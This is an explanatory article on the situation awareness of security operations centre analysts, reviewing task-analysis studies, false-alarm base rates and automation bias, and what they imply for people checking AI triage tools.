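# Situation awareness of cyber defence analysts: what task analysis shows about working with automated tools and AI

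## The analyst's job, the tools and the meaning of situation awareness

Cyber defence analysts examine and interpret signs of attack on an organisation's computer networks. Many work in a security operations centre (SOC), where a team monitors the organisation's systems and responds to break-ins. Analysts rarely see an attack directly, so they have to work out what is going on from what automated tools record about traffic and machines. Researchers call the resulting understanding situation awareness, a term from aviation. Cyber-cognitive situation awareness (CCSA) is the analyst's understanding of what is happening on the networks, as distinct from the data the tools hold.

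The distinction matters in practice now that AI systems read alerts, look up the background and propose a verdict, which an analyst then accepts or rejects. To catch such a system's mistakes, an analyst needs some of the understanding that the job required before the system was introduced. It is hard to say how much of that understanding, or which parts, without a clear view of what the job involves.

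### From sensor to ticket

On 10 November 2021 an attacker got into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed the break-in from the centre's incident report and alert logs. The attacker had tried several other machines the day before and failed. At 03:42 the attacker connected to a misconfigured database on "server D", and by 03:44 was downloading three files onto it. Server D then began to scan the internet, trying at least 250 outside machines on port 8888 (a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections).

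The scan set off an alert, a message from an automated tool that some activity may be an attack. Alerts start at a sensor, which is software that records network traffic, or activity on a single machine, and compares it with a set of rules. A sensor built to spot break-ins is called an intrusion detection system. When a rule matches, the system issues an alert with a time, the addresses involved and a category, and sends it to the SIEM (security information and event management system). The SIEM collects alerts and logs from many sources and shows them to analysts on one screen. Logs are the records that computers keep of logins, connections and programs run.

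Some alerts never reach a person. Australian government guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), describes software that responds automatically according to a prepared playbook, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a password. Since 2020, NCSA has had a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind certain alerts.

The rest wait for triage, the first examination of an alert, which ends in closing it or passing it on. In many SOCs this falls to junior, "tier-1" analysts. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) set out four kinds of information that such an analyst should ideally check in order. For server D, the steps would be roughly as follows. The analyst first checks whether the rule matters for this network, and then whether server D has set off other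 alerts or the same alert has fired before. The third step is to find out what sort of machine server D is and how it normally behaves. Finally, the analyst examines the evidence of an attack to establish what someone tried, who it was and whether it worked. In an earlier experiment with ten analysts, the same group found that following this order raised the odds of correctly judging an alert malicious or benign by 167 per cent.

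NCSA's analysts reached the right one. They blocked traffic to and from server D, opened a ticket (the written record of a case), confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related servers. Forensic work on the machine was still continuing in late December. With most alerts, an analyst just picks a category and closes them.

Analysts sometimes close alerts about real attacks. At the commercial SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, analysts close alerts about failed attacks on internet-facing machines, as they do with harmless activity, and escalate only attacks that succeeded. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a SOC that monitors other organisations' networks, describes a similar convention, in which an event counts as an incident only if at least one attack step against a customer's machine worked. This is sensible practice, but it complicates measurement.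 Researchers who score an analyst or an AI system need a ground truth, the known correct answer for each alert. If they take it from a SOC's own records, the alerts labelled "benign" may include failed attacks.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a network produces one million events a day, and 20 of them belong to an attack. The detector is good: it raises an alert on 90 per cent of attack events and on only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It will catch 18 of the 20. It will also raise about 1,000 alerts on the 999,980 harmless events. The analyst therefore faces some 1,018 alerts, of which 18 are real, a share of 1.8 per cent. In general:

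share of alerts that are real = (attack rate × detection rate) ÷ (attack rate × detection rate + (1 − attack rate) × false-alarm rate)

Raising the detection rate barely helps, because catching all 20 attack events would lift the share of alerts that are real only to 2 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would lift that share to about 15 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to raise fewer than two false alarms per 100,000 harmless events. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate is what limits any intrusion detector's usefulness, and that the rate it would need may be out of reach. The fallacy in the title is the natural assumption that an alert from a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks is 90 per cent likely to be real.

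Real attacks account for a larger share of alerts in the invented network than they did at NCSA. Yang and colleagues counted 115 million network alerts there between 2018 and 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and could tie 0.01 per cent of them to successful attacks. Even those alerts were clustered, with about 1,100 coming from the break-in at server D alone. There were eleven known successful attacks in the period, so there were probably long stretches in which analysts should have escalated nothing.

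The sensor was right about many of the other 99.99 per cent. At least 27 per cent of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were known as benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is correct, but a SOC may know that an old system needs that version and choose to ignore the alert. For the analyst, such an alert is a false alarm even though the sensor worked correctly. Improving the sensor alone would not remove it, because it is harmless for reasons specific to the organisation.

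The rarity of real attacks also affects how well people detect them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier laboratory work in which participants became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. It also describes an experiment in which Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on simulated alerts of which 52 per cent were real and another on alerts of which 12 per cent were real. Both groups then judged the same mixture of alerts, 32 per cent of which were real. The group trained with more real alerts caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Even 12 per cent is far higher than the proportion of real attacks in a working analyst's queue.

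The opposite error is the missed attack, a real attack that someone judges harmless or never notices. Four of the eleven successful attacks at NCSA were undetectable from the network alerts, so an analyst could have judged every alert correctly and still missed those four attacks. This is one reason a count of correct verdicts does not fully measure how well a person or an AI system understands the state of a network.

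### Perception, comprehension, projection

The standard account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher whose early work included studies of fighter pilots. It has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

In the case of the server D alert, perception means noticing that the machine has tried to contact 250 outside addresses, noting the time, and finding the unfamiliar inbound connection and the three downloads a little earlier. Comprehension means putting these facts together and concluding that someone else is probably controlling the machine, because it has no reason to scan anybody. The same scan would be routine from a computer that a research group uses to survey the internet. Projection means predicting what the intruder will do with the machine. An analyst who had understood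 the first scan could have expected attempts to break into the hosts it found, and the record does show 1,069 login attempts and a round of password guessing against outside machines.

An analyst can succeed at one level and fail at the next. They may have every relevant record on the screen and misread it, or correctly conclude that server D is compromised and fail to ask which machine is next. Tools mostly help with the first level. In *Cyber SA*, Barford, Dacier and colleagues (2010) call intrusion detection "a very primitive element" of awareness, because the detector only flags an event that may be part of an attack. Recognising the attack is a further step. They add that an analyst must also know whether the information is true, complete and fresh, which is easy to miss in a bare reading of the three levels. This may be the most important item on their list for anyone overseeing an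 automated investigation, since a confident conclusion drawn from half the logs looks much like one drawn from all of them.

An alert leaves out most of what an analyst needs for comprehension. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, lists five things a SOC must know about the organisation it protects in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022): its mission, its legal obligations, its machines and data, the normal habits of its users, and the attackers likely to take an interest in it. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) provide some experimental support for MITRE's emphasis on this knowledge. In their study, which *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* also describes, they gave people a simulated detection system and found that general security expertise helped, but knowledge of the particular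 network did more for the accuracy of their decisions.

### Why a network is harder to be aware of than a cockpit

A pilot who doubts an instrument can often look out of the window, but analysts know the network only through software that someone configured. They see nothing where nobody installed a sensor. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that control who may log in. Events on the other two do not appear in the SIEM, so an empty screen can mean either that the network is quiet or that a feed is missing.

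Barford and colleagues estimate that cyber situations also usually evolve orders of magnitude faster than physical ones. On server D, the download came two minutes after the first successful connection. People take longer to understand an attack. NCSA detected 66 per cent of its successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a network also changes its structure while analysts monitor it. People add machines, move services and change their habits. Each change shifts what counts as normal, so a SOC has to retune its rules continually. Experience with one network also only partly applies to the next. In the data used in *Ruling the Unruly*, a large educational institution had roughly ten times as many internal addresses as an IT services company and more than fifty times as many alerts.

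Finally, intruders, unlike the weather, try to hide. They delete logs, or use the legitimate administration tools already on a machine so that their activity looks like maintenance. Some target the analyst's attention directly. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, describe attacks that flood a SIEM with innocuous signals to wear analysts down before the real attack.

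### Watching a machine do the work

Attention fades even without such help. During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss the blips of U-boats after about half an hour at the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect in the laboratory with a pointer that moved around a blank dial and occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Correct detections fell by 10 per cent within the first 30 minutes. Guidetti and colleagues report that an experienced analyst's ability to find threats in a SIEM can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. They rely on a study in which 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watched for three memorised addresses and a line on a graph in 40-minute sessions. This task is much simpler than triage, as Guidetti and colleagues stress, so the figure is better evidence that the decline happens than of when it starts during a real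 shift.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Unlike a tired analyst who misses the signal, a biased analyst could find it but accepts the machine's answer. The bias can also occur when nobody looks because no tool raised an alert. SOCs were familiar with the problem before AI assistants arrived. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) note that analysts under a constant stream of poor alerts start to skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity score that the tool assigns. This is understandable, because if 99 alerts in 100 are harmless, an analyst who accepts "benign" without looking is right nearly every time and gets almost no feedback when wrong.

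Automation can also erode the understanding people need to check it. Human-factors researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop performance loss" for what happens when people who supervise an automated system are slower or worse at taking over when it fails, because they have lost skill or no longer know what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to give advice) take over a navigation task and then fail. Low situation awareness accompanied slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept made a considerable difference, and the researchers thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

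If this carries over to security work, an analyst who reads an AI system's summary of server D may know less about it than one who searched the logs, even if the summary is accurate. A navigation exercise from the 1990s is not enough evidence to settle that, and summaries may give analysts time for a wider view that searching never allowed. Early on, researchers in Endsley's field proposed intermediate arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic work to keep operators involved, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores these arrangements.

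### Taking the job apart

Designing such an arrangement for a SOC requires knowing which parts of the work build the analyst's understanding. Task analysis breaks a job into goals, steps and decisions. Cognitive task analysis also records the knowledge, cues and reasoning behind each decision. For example, a task analysis might list the step "check the machine's other alerts", while a cognitive task analysis would also record what an experienced analyst looks for among those alerts and why a novice would overlook it.

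A variant called goal-directed task analysis starts with goals and works down to the information they require. For server D, the goal might be to find out whether an outsider controls it. One decision under that goal is whether the scan was authorised. To decide this, the analyst needs to know who runs the server and what it normally does. A piece of information or understanding that a decision depends on is called an awareness requirement. *The awareness of operators* (2024) used interviews to apply the method to SOCs that protect critical infrastructure.

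Interviews are the most common source of material, and they can be quite structured. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) describes a sequence that begins by asking a practitioner to break a task into three to six steps and mark those that take hard thinking. A longer interview then asks for real examples from the marked steps, such as a time when the expert noticed that something should have happened and didn't, or had to rely on experience to avoid being fooled by the equipment. (Novices, according to the second question, "usually believe whatever the equipment says".) For each example, the interviewer records why it was difficult and which cues the expert used. Asking about past incidents can uncover rare events and the reasons behind decisions. But it depends on what people remember and can put into words, and they tell the story knowing how it ended.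 Hypothetical scenarios don't rely on memory of an incident, but they show what people think they would do.

Observation shows which screens analysts open, whom they ask and what they skip, including habits they would never think to mention, but it does not show why they do these things. Software that logs every search and filter has the same gap, because an analyst may filter on one address to test a theory or just to clear the screen. Successful attacks are also so rare that an observer could sit in a SOC for weeks without seeing anyone handle one.

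Recording analysts as they work and think aloud fills part of that gap. Because attacks are rare, Kersten and colleagues replayed the traffic from ten of them into a working SOC's sensors. They mixed the resulting 22 alerts with 178 ordinary ones and had five junior analysts talk through 400 investigations in total. The analysts often relied on assumptions about an alert without looking at all the relevant evidence, which an interview would probably not have revealed. However, talking can change how a person works, and people may never voice judgements that have become automatic. The five analysts were also interns with about three months' experience, so their habits are little evidence of what an expert knows.

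## Interviews with 41 analysts in US defence and industry

In 2004 and 2005, a group of researchers studied the daily work of American cyber defence analysts, partly because the people who built tools for them seldom met any. They interviewed and observed 41 analysts at seven organisations in the US Department of Defense and industry, and described the study in *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (D’Amico, Whitley and colleagues, 2005). D’Amico and Whitley (2008) gave a longer account in *The real work of computer network defense analysts*, which Conti, Goodall and Ma (2008) included in the proceedings of a workshop on security visualisation.

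Most of the 41 interviewees were working analysts with varying levels of expertise, and a few were managers who did not analyse traffic day to day. The researchers focused on people who look at network data to decide whether an attack is under way and who is behind it. They left out people who test networks for weaknesses, take malicious software apart or look for disloyal insiders.

The researchers asked analysts about their goals, decisions, data sources, tools and biggest difficulties, using a checklist but letting the conversation move beyond it. They also watched analysts at work and reviewed past incidents that had challenged them. They then asked analysts how they would respond to a hypothetical attack by a skilled intruder, which showed what data they would look for and what connections they would draw. The Department of Defense partly funded the work, and the researchers wanted requirements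 for visual displays. That probably explains why the published account is thorough about which data analysts use but gives little detail on how they weigh it.

### From job titles to roles

Vocabulary was the first obstacle. Analysts in different organisations used "event" and "alert" to mean different things, and some objected to calling a tool's message an alert before a person had checked it. Job titles were also an unreliable guide to the work, since one "lead analyst" might do rapid detection, advise colleagues and train juniors. The researchers therefore grouped the work by what people did rather than by title, which gave them six roles.

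| Role | What the analyst does | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Triage analysis | Takes a first look at alerts and the traffic behind them, drops false alarms and passes on the rest | A few minutes |
| Escalation analysis | Investigates what triage passed on, using several sources and months of stored data, and writes incident reports | Hours to weeks |
| Correlation analysis | Searches current and past data for patterns nobody has explained | Days to months |
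| Threat analysis | Adds intelligence from outside the network, such as hacker websites, to identify attackers and forecast attacks | Not given |
| Incident response | Recommends or carries out a reaction, from blocking an address to watching the intruder inside the network | Not given |
| Forensic analysis | Gathers and preserves evidence for law enforcement | Weeks to months |

Most participants did triage. Only 5 per cent, or about two people, mainly did correlation across the whole defence community. Another 5 per cent mainly reviewed old data at the level below for anything that triage and escalation had missed.

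The roles also follow legal boundaries. Most of the analysts could investigate and report but had no authority to act against an intruder. In the Department of Defense, only members of a law enforcement organisation did forensic work.

The researchers drew a workflow diagram for each of the seven organisations, compared them and merged them into one to show how the roles fit together. The 2005 paper also has tables of analysts' goals, decisions, required knowledge and obstacles. Based on the longer account, an entry for escalation might list the goal as finding out how far an attack has got, and the decision as whether it is a violation that the organisation must report. The analyst would need to know which machines have communicated with the attacker or the victim, and whether some odd detail has turned up before. One obstacle is that past incident reports are often free text and hard to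 search. The required knowledge in such a table is a list of awareness requirements, and the obstacles are reasons an analyst may fail to meet them.

### One connection on its way up

D'Amico and Whitley arrange the data in six levels: raw data, interesting activity, suspicious activity, events, incidents and intrusion sets. "Interesting activity" is roughly what the tools present as alerts. From one level to the next, the volume of data generally falls and analysts become more confident that they have found a reportable violation.

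Suppose that at two in the morning a workstation on an air base connects to an unfamiliar address abroad and sends out 40 megabytes. D'Amico and Whitley's descriptions of the analysts' roles largely show who could retrieve information that gets lost in handling such a case, although they do not follow a single case or ask this question themselves.

The connection starts as raw data, one record among many. If the intruder is using a new method, no detection rule matches and no analyst gets an alert. If the record is still in storage, an escalation analyst working on another case could come across the address while searching data from past months, or a correlation analyst could notice that the workstation contacts it every night. Both analysts need a decent search tool. Analysts who can search only metadata (who connected to whom, when and how much they sent) will have trouble discovering attacks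 that no existing rule covers.

Suppose a rule does match. A triage analyst, who has a few minutes and usually one source of data, assumes the transfer is a backup and closes the alert as a false alarm. Reviewers who look for what triage missed are best placed to catch the mistake, and about two people in the study had that as their main job. Otherwise, the case might reopen only if a colleague elsewhere sends a tip about the same address.

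If triage passes the connection on as suspicious, the next filter is the organisation's duty to report. The analyst may correctly conclude that an employee was using forbidden file-sharing software, but an organisation that reports only intrusions will drop the case. The dropped case then distorts any ground truth taken from the records, as do the failed attacks that some SOCs close as harmless.

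Once the connection counts as an event, the analyst adds data as well as discarding it. They map every known machine that has communicated with the workstation or the foreign address, along with all the alerts on those machines. If this confirms a serious violation, they write it up as an incident. The report gives the conclusion and the relevant evidence, but it need not include the explanations the analyst ruled out. Analysts in the study wanted "an analytic diary" to keep each piece of evidence with its source and their own notes. Without one, the analyst's memory may be the only record of why the connection wasn't a backup.

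The report then goes up to the analysts who cover the whole department. If other bases have reported the same address, the analysts may group the incidents into an intrusion set, a set of incidents that they suspect have a common source or sponsor. An incident that resembles no other remains a single report. These analysts have the widest view but see the least original evidence, because they work mainly from reports. They can ask a base for the underlying traffic, and they can have the sensors adjusted so that the next connection to that address raises an alert even if the first one did not.

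An analyst who oversees automated triage would therefore need access to the alerts that the software closes as well as those it escalates, because some are closed wrongly. In 2005, hardly anyone had the job of checking closed alerts for such mistakes.

### Awareness spread over an organisation

D'Amico and Whitley match this workflow to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They assign triage to perception, and escalation and most correlation to comprehension. Projection comes last, when analysts with a view of many organisations compare incidents, bring in intelligence and make forecasts. These forecasts go back to the start of the process as tips on what to look for.

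Endsley's levels describe what one person understands, but in this workflow they also correspond to different analysts' jobs. One analyst perceives, another comprehends and a third, perhaps in another city, projects. This division fairly describes who does most of each kind of work, but taken literally it is misleading about what each person needs to know, because a triage analyst who only perceived could not tell a backup from a theft. D'Amico and Whitley write that comprehension begins during triage, as the analyst forms a mental picture of how an alert might fit an attacker's actions, and that escalation involves some guessing about what the attacker will do if nobody blocks them. A SOC that took the labels literally might wrongly decide that whoever checks an automated triage system only needs to see the alerts.

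The recommended displays also differ by role. A triage display should be simple, showing the alert and the traffic that matched the rule in colour, with quick access to the raw data. An escalation display should show which machines have communicated with each other, along with a timeline. Both should give the analyst context, such as earlier incident reports and the organisation's own list of addresses to watch.

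### Analysts and managers at a national laboratory

Five years later, Erbacher, Frincke and colleagues (2010), in *A multi-phase network situational awareness cognitive task analysis*, did similar work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They also wanted to design better tools, and collected much the same information about processes, goals, concerns and data. The main difference is that they sought out managers as well as analysts, so their participants had different degrees of responsibility for decisions about the network.

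Their task-flow diagram has five main tasks: assessment, detailed assessment, response, audit and "big picture". The first three roughly match triage, escalation and incident response. The "big picture" task places individual attacks in their wider situation, a job D'Amico and Whitley mostly leave to specialists in correlation and threats. The scope also includes checking the network for weaknesses, which the earlier study excluded.

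Both studies describe triage as a task that should take minutes, but they seem to differ on what the analyst looks at in that time. D'Amico and Whitley describe someone reading individual alerts and packets who has not yet connected them with anything else, whereas Erbacher and colleagues place triage at "a highly abstract, situational-awareness level". Some of this difference may come from who was interviewed, as a manager has less reason to open a packet. It still matters when designing the screen on which an analyst checks an AI system's verdict, and neither study tested whether raw detail or an overview leads to better judgements.

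In *EEVi*, Sethi, Paci and Wills later drew on both studies to build a framework for evaluating security displays. They included both descriptions of triage in one guideline without noting the tension between them. Their eight analyst tasks are D'Amico and Whitley's six roles plus two more, assessing the impact of a breach and supporting services such as training. They used published task analyses because they considered lack of access to experts the main obstacle to research in the area. D'Amico and Whitley had hoped for this kind of reuse. But later work that repeats the six roles may be relying on interviews with the same 41 analysts, which is much weaker support than new interviews would provide.

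### Three hours with one expert

New interviews with analysts are hard to get. In late 2019, Schuster, Fausett and colleagues asked the managers of a SOC at a large networking company for one of their most proficient people. They got about three hours with an investigator who had 16 years in cybersecurity. They published the result in *Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response* (2024), partly to show that even such a small study is worth having.

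The researchers give several reasons why there are so few larger studies. Task analysis often takes several long sessions with experts, and cybersecurity professionals are in short supply, so their employers want them at work. An estimate from aviation is that a four-hour data collection costs between $2,400 and $16,400, depending on the method and hourly rates. Security organisations are also secretive, and are unlikely to give an outsider who plans to publish free access to a security operations centre. Confidentiality ruled out even audio recording of these interviews, so four people took notes and compared them afterwards, and most of what the paper reports is paraphrase. *Unlocking User-Centered Design Methods* shows the effect on research. It reports only one paper in five years, at the main workshop on security visualisation, that had involved users throughout the design process, starting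 before anyone built the tool.

The expert's account overlaps with the 2005 findings in several places. The expert said of incident response, "We are not prevention. We are murder investigators." D'Amico and Whitley had also found that most analysis dealt with past events. The company had tiers much like triage and escalation. Most of the first tier's staff were contractors outside the United States, who passed on anything complicated.

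From there an investigator usually kept a case to the end. The company would have liked more teamwork, but handing over a case was difficult because investigators struggled to write down what they knew and to absorb what others had written. Data therefore moved from role to role less neatly than the diagram suggests. The same difficulty may arise with AI assistants when an analyst takes over a half-finished investigation from software.

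The expert interviewed also said that an investigator can spend a year taking apart malicious software that turns out not to matter. Knowing when to stop takes what the expert called gut instinct, informed by facts such as whether the laptop belongs to an ordinary employee or to the chief financial officer. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how far these findings apply elsewhere, because the study had only one participant, whom management chose.

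### What analysts cannot tell an interviewer

Interviews begin to fail when analysts rely on gut instinct. Some of D'Amico and Whitley's analysts could not describe in advance the patterns they looked for, but would "know it when they see it". An interviewer can record that an expert has this skill without learning which cues trigger it. The researchers also watched people work, but observation does not reveal those cues either, so later researchers tried having analysts record their reasoning as they worked.

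Even candid analysts cannot report attacks they never noticed, and reviews of past incidents start from incidents that somebody found. Interviews are therefore a poor guide to missed attacks, the errors that someone overseeing an automated system would most want to understand.

The 2008 findings also do not include any score for how often the analysts were right. They describe the knowledge that practitioners use or believe they need, some of which may make little difference to their accuracy. D'Amico and Whitley also chose to describe what the seven organisations had in common and leave out exceptional cases. That was reasonable for a first description of the field, but any unusual practices that worked well would be missing.

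### What has aged since 2005

D'Amico and Whitley wrote that the work "will not be automated in the near future". In their hierarchy, software reduced raw data to alerts, and people did the rest of the filtering. An AI system that examines alerts and proposes verdicts takes over the next stage as well. An analyst who receives its output starts roughly where an escalation analyst used to, with a case already judged suspicious. Schuster and colleagues concede that their own interview had aged by the time they published it, because software could by then do more of the filtering that the contractors had done in 2019. One cause of the change is the labour shortage that also keeps experts away from researchers. In *Identifying expertise gaps in cyber incident response*, Nyre-Yu describes how the shortage has led to the development of new technology to relieve the pressure on organisations.

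The raw data have changed too. Triage analysts in the 2005 study could often read the contents of network traffic. By 2019, so much traffic was encrypted that the networking company's expert described traditional analysis as hard, and investigators were turning to records from the machines themselves. The company was indexing three billion events an hour.

Other findings are probably less dated. The limits on who may act against an intruder come from law and policy, so better software does not remove them. Analysts still need to know what is normal on their own network. In 2005 they also spent considerable time converting data formats and putting together reports, and were enthusiastic about tools that would do this for them. AI systems now offer some of that help.

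Novices commonly learned the job by starting in triage under a senior analyst, where the cases they met widened the range of violations they could recognise. If software closes most of the routine alerts, new analysts will see fewer of them, and SOCs will need another way to train the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The interviews do not show how much novices learned from triage, so it is hard to estimate how much they would lose.

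## The 2016 study that named cyber-cognitive situation awareness

By 2016, most published research on "cyber situation awareness" was about software. Researchers measured how well a system fused data from several sensors into one picture, but they seldom checked what the person looking at the picture knew. Gutzwiller, Hunt and Lange (2016) objected to this in *A task analysis toward characterizing cyber-cognitive situation awareness* and named the neglected human part "cyber-cognitive situation awareness".

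Gutzwiller and colleagues argue by analogy for studying the person. Network defence requires people and machines to combine information and make decisions while the situation and the priorities keep changing. In other fields with those features, the operator's awareness matters a great deal, so the team expected a defender's awareness to be "paramount to the quality of decision outcomes". That expectation was reasonable, but results from other fields, such as aviation, are not evidence about network defence.

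Cyber-cognitive situation awareness (CCSA) covers all three of Endsley's levels, but only as the analyst holds them in mind. A SIEM therefore has no CCSA. Two analysts looking at the same screen can have different amounts of it, and a SOC can buy a tool that shows more without changing its analysts' CCSA. The adjective is clumsy but useful, because people had been using "cyber situation awareness" for both the software's output and the analyst's understanding.

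To find out what CCSA consists of, Gutzwiller and colleagues used cognitive task analysis to look for analysts' goals and the elements of awareness those goals require. They meant this work to come before any evaluation of tools. To test whether a new display improves awareness, a researcher has to ask analysts about the situation and score their answers, and the questions have to cover things that matter to the job. Without a list of those things, the researcher will probably ask about whatever the display shows, and the display will score well. The 2016 study was a step towards a measure of awareness, and it did not test whether more aware analysts make better decisions.

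Later papers use the 2016 study differently. *From Evidence to Decisions* (Raynor, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of how cyber defence teams report their findings, cites it for the point that an analyst's ability to act depends heavily on trusting the inputs. If so, analysts also have to know how reliable their sources are. Guidetti and colleagues define CCSA as human operators' awareness of threats, which seems too narrow, since much of an analyst's work is recognising harmless activity. They then shorten the term to "situational awareness", dropping "cognitive", the word that separated the person from the tool. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, still has to explain the difference between the technical side (sensors and data fusion) and the cognitive side (human sensemaking), and covers only the cognitive side.

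### How awareness came to mean a property of software

Three years earlier, Tyworth, Giacobe and colleagues had made much the same complaint in *A human-in-the-loop approach to understanding situation awareness in cyber defence analysis* (2013). They found that almost all researchers cited Endsley's model of a person's awareness but studied the equipment instead.

They suggest two reasons. One is that much of the research drew on the JDL model (from the Joint Directors of Laboratories), which describes how software combines sensor data in stages. Roughly, object refinement identifies what the sensors have picked up, situation refinement works out how those things are related, and threat refinement assesses what danger they pose. The stages resemble perception, comprehension and projection. A researcher who had built software for situation refinement could easily describe its output as comprehension,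 although no person had comprehended anything yet.

Tyworth and colleagues' other explanation is that much of this research aimed to build better sensors and displays rather than to study awareness itself. The researchers assumed that these would improve analysts' awareness, and few of them looked at how analysts performed with the tools they already had. They also concentrated on intrusion detection, although defending a network in practice includes policy, forensics, repairs and administration.

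The habit persists in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), which begins by describing cyber situational awareness as the analyst's ability to tell malicious events from benign ones. In its framework, however, software generates awareness at all three levels. An alert counts as perception, a graph of the causally linked events around the alert counts as comprehension, and a forecast of the attack counts as projection. Another program then uses this material to rank the alerts. Karunasingha and colleagues state that they do not model human cognitive limits, and a study of automated ranking does not need to. But "comprehension" here is a graph, and a SOC manager would be misreading the paper to conclude that installing the software would give analysts comprehension.

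### In the person, in the tool or across both

The loose usage reflects a disagreement about where awareness resides. Tyworth and colleagues describe three positions, taken from the human-factors researcher Neville Stanton and co-authors. In the cognitive view, awareness is in the person's head; in the technological view, it is in the equipment; and in the distributed view, it is spread across both.

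An invented case helps show why the choice matters. A payroll clerk at a hospital in Leeds normally logs in from home or the office. At 21:50 on a Thursday, someone logs in with the clerk's password from an address in Lisbon. An AI assistant finds the clerk's approved request for leave in Portugal and proposes the verdict "benign". The request also shows that the leave ended on Tuesday, which undermines the verdict, but the analyst accepts the verdict without opening the request.

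On the cognitive view, the analyst is unaware that the leave has ended, regardless of what the assistant retrieved. This view has a large practical advantage because researchers can measure awareness by comparing what a person reports with the ground truth. It accounts less well for teams, whose awareness seems to be more than the sum of their members', and for the way people use tools to avoid remembering things. Applied strictly to AI assistants, it would require analysts to read everything the assistant read, so the assistant would save them no time.

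In the technological view, a device is aware of the information it holds. Tyworth and colleagues give the example of a car's satellite navigation, which holds the route, the traffic and the fuel consumption and displays them to the driver. In the Leeds case, this view places the fault in the display, because the date was already in the system. The remedy is to print the end date of the leave next to the verdict. That may well be the easiest improvement available, and the technological view is useful for finding remedies of this kind.

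Its weakness is the assumption that people who have access to information will understand it. Tyworth and colleagues cite the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots reacted wrongly to faulty sensor data, and observe that people's awareness can deteriorate even while their instruments convey information. An analyst could look at "leave ended Tuesday" under a large green "benign" and still approve the verdict.

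On the distributed view, nobody has to know everything. The assistant holds the leave request, the analyst knows the hospital and a manager knows the clerk. The arrangement works if the right fact reaches whoever needs it in time. The analyst therefore also needs to know some things about the assistant, such as which records it searched and which it can't reach. Psychologists call knowing what one's colleagues know "transactive memory", a term Daniel Wegner introduced in 1985. Tyworth and colleagues treat it as a specialised form of cyber situation awareness, and note that research on it had often considered only human colleagues. The concept could naturally extend to AI assistants.

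Nobody is sure how to measure awareness that is spread over people and machines. Some researchers have proposed rating how well team members coordinate. Others use the team's performance as a stand-in, but this assumes that more awareness improves performance, so it can't test whether that is true. The distributed view also makes it easy to credit the analyst and the assistant jointly with a fact that neither used. In the Leeds case, the pair could be said to have had the date, but they closed the alert without using it.

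The distributed view probably describes ordinary SOC work best. For oversight, though, the cognitive view seems the right standard, at least for the few facts that could reverse a verdict, because a person must know a fact to use it to catch an error. Tyworth and colleagues think the distributed view may suit cyber defence better, yet they planned to measure awareness largely by pausing a simulation and questioning individuals, a technique from the cognitive tradition. Their choice is understandable, since only the cognitive view had a well-established way of measuring awareness.

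### Facts that somebody else in the organisation has

Fieldwork by Tyworth and colleagues supports the distributed view well. They watched a student team in a cyber defence war game and professional analysts in a large corporation and in government. They also interviewed specialists from industry, government, education and the military for about an hour each. They found that awareness was divided among four areas of work (intrusion detection, policy, network operations and strategic analysis), and that only part of the relevant information passed between them.

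People in policy and operations often did not know how much malicious activity their network attracted, because the intrusion analysts stopped it without reporting it. Tyworth and colleagues compare the policy and operations staff to a commander who does not know the enemy is probing the line, because the outpost never reported the squad it drove off. The analysts concentrated so hard on finding and blocking malicious traffic that they had no attention left for the wider picture. One interviewee said this could cause them to miss attacks.

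Information also failed to reach the analysts. It was not uncommon for an analyst to diagnose traffic as suspicious, then learn from the network's administrators that they had approved it. Threat specialists regularly asked for information on traffic to or from a particular device without explaining why, so the analysts watched that traffic without knowing what would be significant.

Both problems carry over to AI assistants. An assistant that can search only the SOC's own logs will misjudge approved traffic, as the analysts did, because the approval is recorded elsewhere, or perhaps not at all. If the assistant closes alerts without telling the analysts, they may come to know as little about routine attacks as the policy staff did.

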